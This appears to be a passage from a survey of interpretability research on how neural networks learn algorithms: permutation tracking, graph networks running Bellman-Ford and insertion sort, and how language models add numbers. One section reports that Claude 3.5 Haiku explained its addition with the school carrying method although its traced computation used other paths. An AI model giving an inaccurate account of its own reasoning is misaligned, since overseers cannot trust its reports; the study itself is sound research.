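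The probes divided the models in the same way. In both groups, the share of readable states grew roughly exponentially with depth. Probes could read parity from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only at the last layer, or never, in the associative models. With three objects, a probe on the parity-associative models gave the correct state a probability of about a third after roughly the second layer, the same as guessing among the three orders with the right parity.

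The two kinds of model also differed in their attention patterns. Early heads in the parity-associative models attended mostly to odd permutations, as counting them would require. Li, Guo and Andreas scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest scores in parity-associative models were 90.1 per cent with three objects and 83.6 per cent with five, compared with 3.3 and 5.9 per cent in associative models. In the associative models, the strongest attention links formed a tree that reached further back in later layers, though with some redundant and crossing branches.

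The difference also appeared during training. Parity-associative models first learned to give the right parity at all 100 positions and only then learned the states. Associative models learned both together and tended to train faster and reach a lower loss.

Several kinds of measurement agree, so the two groups are unlikely to be an artefact of one method. But Li, Guo and Andreas describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient conditions. The doubling pattern shows how far information travels in each layer but doesn't identify that information. A more direct test of the scan would look for the partial products, such as the product of permutations 5 to 8 at position 8 after layer 2, and swap one for another. The evidence for the parity step is stronger, because few other mechanisms would give answers that are right except for their parity. Its one weakness is that the parity-associative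 algorithm, unlike the other three, did not come from earlier work. If Li, Guo and Andreas devised it after seeing how their models behaved, the match is less impressive as a prediction.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, made this kind of swap in recurrent networks, which carry a single internal state from one input to the next. They trained six networks on the 60 even permutations of five objects. At the stage of training they tested, the networks tracked the places of two objects but not the other three. They copied a small part of the internal state, three or seven directions, from a donor run into another run. Over the next 50 inputs, the predictions matched the two places implied by the donor run 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of the time.

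### A correct step in a weaker solution

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about their training length, after which accuracy dropped sharply. Li, Guo and Andreas recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98 per cent. This length was the same for parity and the full state in associative models, but shorter for the full state in parity-associative models. The associative models also tended to stay accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did.

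So the scan for the remaining information fails before the parity step, which counts odd permutations, gives the right parity at any length and takes few layers. Zhang and Li's algebra may explain why. They show that for five objects, parity is the only partial description of a stretch of permutations that can be combined with the same description of another stretch without further information. The scan that computes the remaining information therefore has to take parity into account as well.

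With five objects, a network that had learned only parity would pick the right state one time in 60, or 1.67 per cent, which is twice the rate of random guessing. Zhang and Li's four-layer transformers, trained from scratch, came very close to this at positions 17 to 100. Their parity accuracy ranged from 79 to nearly 100 per cent across runs, but when they got the parity right, they got the state right only 1.65 to 1.66 per cent of the time. In one run with four objects, the same pattern remained after five million training updates.

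Zhang and Li proved that parity is also the only information about the state that a model can always recover if it ignores the order of the permutations. Shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed their transformers' predictions at these positions, so the transformers behaved much like counters. The recurrent networks did better. With five objects, three GRUs, a type of recurrent network, first learned parity, then also the place of one object, then the places of two. Two of the three went on to track the whole order.

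The same rule can therefore be a sound step in an exact algorithm or, if the network learns nothing more, a shortcut that rarely gives the right state. The parity rule itself may be only partly learned. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of random sequences of 0s and 1s, and accuracy fell when the test sequences had a different proportion of 1s. The networks did worse on counts of 1s that were rare in training, which would be expected if the MLP had learned which familiar counts are odd rather than a general rule. A recurrent network made no errors on the same tests.

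Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a "shortcut", even if it is exact. An associative scan is a shortcut in this sense, but not in the way that counting brackets or ignoring carries is. They point out that a partly learned shallow solution can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as an ordinary shortcut does, when it depends on quantities that training covers only in part, such as the count of 1s. When they trained transformers to write out intermediate states and attend mainly to recent ones, the networks learned a step-by-step solution that also worked on longer sequences.

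Even a correct scan has a length limit. Standard transformers have separate weights in each layer, so a network that has learned to join stretches of 32 permutations in one layer must learn separately to join stretches of 64 in the next. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found that transformers share little of what they learn across sequence lengths, and that training on one length can even harm performance on another. Recurrent networks, which apply the same step each time, did benefit at one length from data at others. Some transfer is still possible in transformers. Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 models on progressively longer sequences, and all five mastered the first 25 positions. When they moved on to 50, the two associative models could already handle the extra length, but the three parity-associative models could not.

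### Steering the choice

A model's type and starting weights had more effect than its size on which mechanism it learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a model learned by training it on an intermediate task first. In one such task, models with random starting weights learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents whose "words" were the six permutations of three objects. Each document drew on a mixture of four topics, which used some permutations more than others. When these models then trained on the permutation-tracking task, they always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random sequences of the same symbols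 had no such effect, so the additional training alone did not explain the result.

Training first on parity alone had the opposite effect, leading models to the parity-associative algorithm. This happened even with Pythia models pretrained on text, which would normally have learned the associative one. However, in these experiments Li, Guo and Andreas classified models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, not by patching. A model that has just practised parity is likely to get it right at lengths where it still gets the state wrong, whatever mechanism it goes on to learn. The parity result may therefore be due partly to the way they classified models. This objection does not apply to the artificial documents, which gave no direct practice in either parity or tracking.

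### Larger models and ordinary language

The difficulty with long sequences persists in much larger models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of update to a program's variables, including setting a constant, assigning a new value, adding to the current value and swapping two variables. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two but fell to chance on additions and swaps as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The additions need only a counter that wraps around, which a shallow transformer can implement in principle, so the depth limit for five-object permutations cannot explain the failure on additions. These scores do not show which mechanism the models use.

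In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B work out where objects are. The models read about objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move some of them, and then completed a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last token of CodeLlama's prompt, probes for whether a mentioned object was in the box being asked about were nearly 90 per cent accurate (chance was 50). Probes for the location of every mentioned object were less than 30 per cent accurate (chance was about 12). The box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers either. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the question is clear, rather than updating the boxes step by step.

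They contrast this with Li, Guo and Andreas's findings, but the test across layers does not rule out a scan. In the eight-step example, the last position holds products of the most recent permutations before it holds the final state, so a probe there would not detect earlier states.

Their analysis of removal is better evidence that the models don't track the boxes. CodeLlama marks a removed object at the token for its name, and this mark makes the object a less likely answer for every box. Erasing the mark brought the object back into the answer, but erasing the corresponding information at the box number did not. In the original test, each object appeared in only one box, so a model could answer correctly without using which box the object came from. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 new examples for each of three situations in which this shortcut should fail. The table shows how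 often the models wrongly left the object out, which would be zero for a model that tracked the boxes correctly.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

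The larger model's 1 per cent suggests that it uses the order of instructions to some extent, which a permanent mark on the object would not allow. Erasing the mark at the best single layer corrected 66 per cent of CodeLlama's errors in the first situation and 73 per cent in the second. In the third, where the model also has to detect that the object returned after its removal, this corrected only 24 per cent.

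## Shortest paths and sorting: networks trained to follow textbook algorithms

Researchers can make an algorithm easier to learn by choosing an architecture whose steps resemble the algorithm's own. For shortest paths, they usually choose a graph neural network. Its input is a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. The network stores a vector for each node, and each layer updates that vector using the neighbours' vectors and the lengths of the edges to them. It uses the same weights for every node, so a network trained on graphs of six nodes can run on graphs of 200.

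### One layer for each step

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. Its estimates start at 0 for the source and at some very large number for the rest. Each step then updates every node v by

d(v) ← min over u of [d(u) + w(u, v)],

where u ranges over v's neighbours and v itself, and w(u, v) is the length of the edge between them (zero from v to itself). The best route to v either stays as it was or changes to one that arrives through a neighbour. A layer of the graph network computes

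h(v) ← U(h(v), min over u of M(h(u), w(u, v))),

where h(v) is the vector at v, and M and U are small MLPs. If M adds its two inputs and U passes on the minimum, the layer carries out one step of Bellman-Ford.

Suppose S is the source, with edges to A (length 4) and B (length 1). B also has an edge to A (length 2), and A has an edge to C (length 3).

| Step | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
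| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

After k steps, each estimate is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges. A two-layer network that runs the algorithm should therefore answer 7 for C, even though a route with more edges has length 6.

*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) introduced the term algorithmic alignment for this kind of match. According to *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022), an architecture aligns with an algorithm if we can split it into modules that each correspond to one of the algorithm's subroutines. In theory, a well-aligned network needs fewer training examples. Here the designers supply the minimum and the loop over neighbours, so M only has to learn to add two numbers. But M and U could also learn many other functions, so alignment alone doesn't show that a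 trained network runs Bellman-Ford.

### What a proof of learning requires

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that under certain conditions it must. The network has to combine messages by taking the minimum. Its training set has to include a particular collection of small graphs, most of them paths with a few edges. The training loss has to include a charge for every non-zero weight, and the network has to come within a small amount ε of the lowest possible loss. Its answer for any node in any graph, however large, then satisfies

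(1 − Mε) d ≤ answer ≤ (1 + Mε) d,

where d is the correct distance for that number of steps and M is here the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

The proof works by counting non-zero weights. In a two-layer network whose message and update MLPs each have two layers, the message MLP needs at least three such weights to imitate one step: two to read the neighbour's distance and the edge length, and one to pass on their sum. The update MLP needs at least two more. Two steps therefore need at least ten, and a network with fewer can't fit the training graphs. Extra weights add to the loss without improving the fit, so a network close enough to the lowest loss has exactly ten.

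The training graphs also constrain the values of those weights. If the first layer multiplies distances by a, it must also multiply edge lengths by a. The second layer must then multiply the incoming distances by 1/a and leave the edge lengths unchanged. These conditions are symbolic rules that a tester can check directly by reading the weights.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a low loss. Nerem and colleagues tested this with a penalty on the total size of the weights, since gradient descent can't work directly with a count of them. The test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also ran the two-step networks three times in a row to compute six steps on random graphs of 1,000 nodes. The error rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0041 with the penalty, but from 0.0183 to 0.0951 without it. A network's answers can be passable after one run but too inaccurate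 to use as input for the next.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) reduced the training set to K + 1 graphs for K steps, with a penalty that gradient descent can use. However, the penalty's strength and the edge lengths in the training graphs grow exponentially with K. This paper too gives no guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights. The result also requires the input to mark the source node. Without that mark, no standard graph network of this kind can approximate the distances. In the paper's experiments, the test error was between 0.84 and 0.99 without the mark and about 0.003 with it.

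They also proved a more general theorem that covers several other algorithms, including PageRank cut off after a fixed number of steps. Under this theorem, some finite training set exists on which a low enough loss guarantees accurate answers for inputs of any size, but the theorem doesn't give a way to construct that set. It also covers only the network's outputs, not the procedure that produces them.

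### Ten connections out of 18,240

Nerem and colleagues' result provides a known answer for testing circuit discovery. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network in nearly the same way and tested whether an automatic method, *MINAR* (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning), would find the ten weights. Most work on language models treats a whole attention head or MLP as one component, but MINAR treats every neuron as a component and every weight between two neurons as a connection, which gives this network 18,240 connections.

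MINAR scores each connection by attribution patching, multiplying the change in the first neuron's activation when the input is corrupted by the gradient at the second neuron. To corrupt a graph, He and colleagues set every edge length to zero and swapped the starting values, giving the source 1,000 and every other node 0. Each neuron runs once per node, so it has many activations on a single graph. MINAR averages the scores over nodes, then over graphs, and takes the absolute value. A slower and more accurate version also averages the gradient over 20 inputs spaced between the corrupted and clean ones.

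MINAR then builds the circuit from complete input-to-output paths. It takes the highest-scoring connection, adds the best-scoring path through it, and moves on to the next connection. The result is always a small network that can run by itself. In the shortest-path network, this circuit was the ten-connection one that the theory predicts.

| | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.0578 |
| The ten connections alone | 0.0545 |
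| The network without the ten connections | 21,870.68 |

The middle row tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and the last row tests whether it is necessary. The test graphs had up to 200 nodes, while the training graphs had at most six. For each node, the loss adds |1 − correct/predicted|, so predicting 0.001 for a distance of 1 adds 999. The enormous loss in the last row therefore means that the damaged network's answers were close to zero, as expected, because the penalty had already shrunk most of the other weights to almost nothing. The experiment confirms that MINAR can find a known circuit, but this one was easy to find, because the shrunken weights also let He and colleagues find the ten connections just by ranking the weights by size.

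A shortcut circuit could pass both tests. The evidence for Bellman-Ford is therefore that these connections are arranged as Nerem and colleagues derived, and that there are few enough of them for a person to write down what they compute. He and colleagues repeated the training from four other sets of starting weights and got circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

### A circuit that shrinks after the network has learned

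The whole network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The ten connections of the final circuit did not yet work by themselves, and the working circuit that MINAR found at that point had 73 connections. It had 31 by epoch 2,000 and ten by epoch 3,000. Unlike in grokking, test performance improved almost as soon as training performance did, and only the circuit's reduction in size came later.

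He and colleagues contrast these extra connections with the vestigial circuits that Li and colleagues proposed for the bracket networks, which would be left over from a cruder rule. The extra connections were a necessary part of a circuit that already generalised, until the penalty gradually made them redundant. A rule that required exactly ten connections would have rejected the network at epoch 1,000, when its answers were already about as good as they would ever be. A network needs exactly ten connections to reach the lowest possible loss, but not to compute distances correctly.

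An earlier version of the experiment left each node out of its own set of neighbours. The minimum then covered only routes through other nodes, and the network had to compare the best of them with the node's existing estimate. It learned to do this with a ReLU, using the identity

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

If the best new route has length 7 and the existing estimate is 4, the ReLU outputs 3 and the result is 7 − 3 = 4. If the new route has length 3, the ReLU outputs zero and the result is 3. The network learned this comparison, which the architecture did not supply. The circuit had 17 connections and reached its final size at about epoch 18,000. Some of the last connections to disappear had been part of the comparison.

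### Reachability read off the distance

He and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks at once, finding distances and predicting which nodes a breadth-first search would reach. This search visits the source's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, ignoring edge lengths. The network has two layers, so the correct answer is "reachable" for any node within two edges of the source. To make the search possible, the input gave each node a second number, 1 for the source and 0 for the others. A graph network could pass the 1 from neighbour to neighbour.

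The trained network labelled every node in the test graphs correctly. MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432, almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford. Its reachability output is

output = −0.2927 n + 2.6463,

where n is the neuron that represents the shortest distance. The network therefore doesn't perform a separate search. It checks whether the distance is small, which works because a node that the algorithm hasn't reached still has an estimate of about 1,000.

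A positive output means "reachable", so the answer changes at n = 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04. The table shows the consequences if the neuron's value is the distance itself.

| Distance from the source | Output | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.77 | reachable |
| 9 | 0.01 | reachable |
| 13 | −1.16 | not reachable |
| 1,000 (no route found) | −290.05 | not reachable |

The third row would be a mistake. A node two edges away, with edge lengths 6 and 7, is at distance 13, and breadth-first search still reaches it. The formula therefore predicts that the network will label nodes unreachable when the path to them is long enough.

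This failure is inferred from the formula, and He and colleagues did not observe it. The distance at which it begins depends on how the neuron's value, n, scales with distance. If n is half the distance, for example, the answer flips at about 18. The weight from the same neuron to the network's distance output would help determine this scale. The longest distance in the training paths that Nerem and colleagues designed is 9, just below the distance at which the answer would flip if n equals the distance. This may be a coincidence, and the training set also contained paths with random edge lengths.

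He and colleagues say that even a large out-of-distribution test could not reveal this shortcut. Their test varied the size and shape of the graphs, but evidently did not vary the edge lengths enough, since no reachable node fell on the wrong side of the cutoff. A different behavioural test probably would reveal it. Multiplying every edge length by ten does not affect breadth-first search, so a network that runs the search should give the same answers as before. Someone could have written that rule in advance from the definition of the task, but in practice the idea of varying edge length came from the circuit.

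The circuit alone labelled 98.31 per cent of the test nodes correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the whole network. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 81.98 per cent, the same as labelling every node reachable. The circuit therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement over that baseline. The other connections must contribute a little, so the whole network's cutoff may not be exactly 9.04.

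In a larger experiment, He and colleagues trained one network on seven graph tasks and found that related tasks used overlapping circuits. Depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before turning back, shared many connections with two tasks whose textbook solutions depend on it. On graphs of 80 nodes, the network was 97.42 per cent accurate on one of these tasks, finding articulation points (nodes whose removal would split the graph), but only 36.42 per cent accurate on depth-first search itself. So although the overlap matches the textbook relationship between the tasks, the shared connections are unlikely to carry out a correct depth-first search.

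### Trained networks beside compiled ones

Researchers can make a more direct comparison by building a network that certainly runs the algorithm. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) did this by neural compilation, calculating a network's weights from a program instead of training them. It compiled breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford into graph attention networks, where each node weights its neighbours by attention. About 500 parameters are enough for the compiled Bellman-Ford network, which stores four numbers at each node: the node's distance, whether the algorithm has reached it, the previous node on its route, and its own label.

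They compared these networks with networks trained on CLRS, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms. CLRS supplies the correct output and hints, which record the algorithm's state after every step. Training on the hints is meant to make a network follow the same steps. The table gives average accuracy on graphs larger than those in training.

| Algorithm | Trained with hints | Trained without hints |
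|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The runs with hints include some with slightly different training settings, so the small differences between the columns may not mean much. But the hints were clearly not necessary for breadth-first search or Bellman-Ford. The networks trained on hints predicted them well only in the first few steps. Similarly, their attention barely resembled the compiled network's at first, and resembled it even less after that. Across many runs, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between a network's accuracy and how closely it followed the algorithm's steps.

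This evidence has two weaknesses. As Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge, a network may keep the right information in a form that the part that predicts hints can't decode. And a compiled network represents only one way to run the algorithm, so a network whose attention differs from it could still be running Bellman-Ford. Their analysis of the architecture gives a more specific reason for doubt. In the standard version, edge lengths affect how much attention a node pays to each neighbour but not the values it receives, so the network has no natural place to add up distances along a route. It may do this in the layers that produce the final answer. When they added edge lengths to the values, average accuracy rose from 86.6 to 90.7 per cent, though the best run hardly improved.

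These networks and He and colleagues' network were both trained to find shortest paths, but under very different conditions. The penalty and the hand-picked graphs in He and colleagues' experiment make Bellman-Ford the solution with the lowest loss, while the benchmark's ordinary training allows many other solutions. Even a network that starts with the right algorithm may not keep it. When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained their compiled networks further, average accuracy fell from 100 per cent to just over 80, with large differences that depended on the order of the training data. Training can also fail to find an algorithm that the architecture is able to run exactly. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained 1,024 Bellman-Ford networks of the smallest size from random starting weights, and the best reached 59 per cent, or 89 per cent with a modified architecture.

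They suggest that training works best for algorithms that do many things in parallel, which would explain the poor results on depth-first search. To rule out simpler explanations, they trained a network on breadth-first search with long, one-node-at-a-time hints like those for depth-first search, and it still scored 92.9 per cent. When they simplified the hints for depth-first search, the score was still only 11.7 per cent.

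### Sorted too early

Sorting is a good test of whether hints work, because different sorting algorithms give the same output through different stages. Insertion sort builds up a sorted section from the left. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 7, 3, 6, and the first three numbers are already in order. The algorithm compares the 3 with the number to its left. The 7 is larger, so they swap, and then the 3 swaps with the 5 for the same reason. The next number, 2, is smaller, so the 3 stays where it is. The list is now 2, 3, 5, 7, 6, and only the 6 still has to be placed.

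In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network on lists of 16 numbers. Each number has a node, and all nodes can exchange messages with each other. The hints give the order of the list so far and the positions the algorithm is working on. Over 1,000 training steps, the error on the final output fell quickly while the error on the hints hardly changed. This suggests that the network learned to sort without learning the algorithm's steps, though hint accuracy might have improved with longer training.

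Mylonas and Spyropoulos then looked for the step at which the sorted order can first be decoded. A trained decoder normally converts the node vectors into a sorted order after the last step. They applied the same decoder after earlier steps, on 64 lists, and counted how many lists came out fully sorted.

| Step | Network's vectors decode as sorted | Insertion sort has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
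| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |

Insertion sort finished at step 14 for 5 of the 64 lists and at step 15 for the other 59. Each step in the hints inserts one number, so 16 numbers take 15 steps, and a list is finished one step early only if its last number is the largest. The chance of that is 1 in 16, so we should expect about 4 such lists in 64.

By step 4, insertion sort has processed only the first five numbers. A vector that already gives the full order must contain information about the other 11, which the algorithm would not have used yet. Early decoding is therefore evidence against insertion sort. It is better evidence than a new probe would provide, because the decoder produces the network's actual answer. A network could run insertion sort alongside a faster method, but the low accuracy on the hints makes that unlikely.

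Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this behaviour "rush-to-output" and acknowledge that early decoding does not show which procedure the network uses instead. Since every node receives messages from all the others, each could count how many numbers are smaller than its own, which gives its place in the order. The network might also sort by repeatedly merging or exchanging groups of numbers, or by some approximate method that works for lists of this length. All of these could produce a sorted list before step 14. The decoder may also do part of the sorting, but it can't do all of it, because the number of lists it decodes correctly rises from 5 to 32 in two steps. To support the counting explanation, a researcher would have to find those counts at the nodes and show that changing one moves a number to a different place.

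### Forcing the network to use discrete states

Designers can restrict what a network's vectors carry from one step to the next, to stop the network from using them to avoid the intended steps. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) made networks move between a fixed set of states and trained them on the algorithm's transitions. The networks got perfect test scores on several problems, and the design made it possible to prove that the learned algorithms are correct for any input.

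Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this approach to insertion sort. In their model, each position in the list has one of six states, such as "the number being inserted", "the number to its left" or "no role at present". After every step, the model reduces each node's vector to a four-bit code for its state. A separate learned switch controls whether two neighbours swap numbers.

The model was trained only on lists of 16 numbers, but it sorted every test list correctly at lengths 16, 64 and 128, and every state matched the reference run. The perfect score at length 128 implies that its individual steps are extremely reliable, because a random list of that length needs about 4,000 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16. If the model got each swap right 99.9 per cent of the time, it would sort fewer than 2 per cent of the 128-number lists without an error.

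Mylonas and Spyropoulos gave the model a great deal of help. They arranged the nodes in a chain, so that only neighbouring numbers could change places. They chose the six states and gave the model the result of every comparison, so it did not have to learn to compare numbers. During training, they supplied the correct states and numbers at every step and corrected the model's prediction of the next ones. The model had to learn only how the states change and when to swap numbers.

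Even then, the model could not learn to sort without one further training signal. Each node exchanges messages only with its neighbours, but the node next in line for insertion has to change state when the current insertion ends, which may happen far away. The model therefore has a virtual node that collects information from the whole chain and broadcasts it. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the virtual node to indicate whether the current insertion had ended, the model sorted every list. Without that signal, it sorted no lists at any length, including 16, although the virtual node still had access to all the information it needed.

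Because the model's states are discrete, researchers can compare them directly with the reference run to see which steps the model takes, without searching for a circuit. The agreement is strong evidence that the model carries out insertion sort at these lengths, but much weaker evidence that networks discover such procedures, since the designers specified most of this one.

The architecture also suggests that accuracy might fall on much longer lists. The virtual node spreads its attention over every connection in the chain, but only the connections between the two numbers being compared matter at each step. Suppose one of these gets 3,000 times the attention of any irrelevant connection. In a list of 128 numbers, which has 254 connections, it would receive about 92 per cent of the total. In a list of 50,000, it would receive about 3 per cent, and the virtual node might no longer detect that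 an insertion had ended. Whether this happens depends on how sharply the trained model focuses its attention, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not test lists longer than 128 numbers.

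## Arithmetic in large language models: heuristics, digit circuits and shared circuits

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, without anyone choosing an algorithm, supplying hints or building the architecture around the algorithm's steps. Researchers therefore have to guess which procedures a model might have learned and then test for them. Since 2024, four groups have each proposed a different account of how language models add, and none of these is the obvious guess, the method taught in school.

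Three of the groups studied open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and the fourth studied a commercial model. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps, so the accuracy figures don't show what current models can do when they can work through a problem step by step. Most of the models treat any number up to several hundred as a single token, so they produce an answer such as 95 in one piece rather than digit by digit.

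### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that models do arithmetic by combining many crude rules, each held in a single neuron. They used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce it.

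Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the sum has a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Take 36 + 59, with four invented neurons that each add 1 to the score of every number they favour.

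| Neuron responds to | Numbers it favours |
|---|---|
| a sum between 90 and 110 | 90 to 110 |
| a first number in the 30s and a second in the 50s | 80 to 100 |
| an odd sum | odd numbers |
| a sum divisible by 5 | multiples of 5 |

Only 95 gets all four points. The next-highest answers, including 85, 93 and 105, get three. If the last neuron doesn't fire, 95 ties with 91, 93, 97 and 99, and the model may give a wrong answer close to the right one.

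Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. That figure is hard to judge alone, because a list with many possible ranges and remainders will fit some neurons by chance. Their ablations are better evidence. When they removed all the neurons matched to one type of rule, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. They could also identify the neurons that mattered for a given prompt using only the rules that the prompt satisfied.

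Prompts that the model got wrong involved more of these neurons than prompts it got right, but the neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's score, so the mistakes were not due to a shortage of rules. Unlike in grokking, the rules also didn't replace an earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from its training, removing the relevant neurons was already very damaging at the first snapshot with good arithmetic.

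### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, together with Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed a single procedure, a version of the Clock method from modular addition. In their account, a model represents a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

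where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle.

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | the sum is divisible by 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | the sum ends in 5 |
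| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | the sum is 95 or 195 |

Every circle returns to its starting point after 100, so only the line separates 95 from 195. As in modular addition, the model needs several circles to tell neighbouring numbers apart. On the largest circle, 94 and 96 are 3.6 degrees from 95, but on the smallest they are on the opposite side from 95.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A standard compression to the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

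Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. That step would identify the algorithm, because a model that represents every number as a helix will represent the sum 95 that way even if it got 95 from a stored table. Clock and Pizza likewise start from the same circles and reach the same answers by different computations.

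### A rough sum and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, computes 36 + 59. They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features, and mapped how those features influence one another on a given prompt. The maps are hypotheses about the original model, and the researchers test them by changing features inside that model.

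The map for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. On one, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct sum. This works only if the rough estimate is off by less than 5, and here it is off by 3.

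The model has therefore memorised the addition table for single digits, but the map shows no carrying. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, its reply gave the school method of adding 6 + 9 = 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The map for that conversation contained the same two paths as before, so a model's description of its procedure can match the textbook even when its computation doesn't.

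The last-digit feature was active in other kinds of prompt too, including a table of astronomical measurements and academic references. One reference cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence for the lookup account, which predicts that particular wrong answer. But the researchers chose their cases from the method's successes, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

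### One circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, proposed that models compute the units, tens and hundreds digits in separate groups of neurons. For each digit position, they selected neurons whose activation best distinguished one pair of digits from another, such as 7 + 1 from 4 + 3. They then swapped one group's activations between two sums.

For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units digit has its own circuit, copying that circuit's activations from the second sum into the first should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps during addition produced exactly the predicted number in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

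These rates are far above what random damage would produce, since there are hundreds of possible wrong answers. But the swaps also did some damage. In the smaller model, the units swap lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points but raised that of the predicted answer by only 31. About 30 points went to numbers that can't be made by combining the two answers' digits. The circuits are also large. On average, about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5 per cent. The reported rates are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best of seven selection thresholds.

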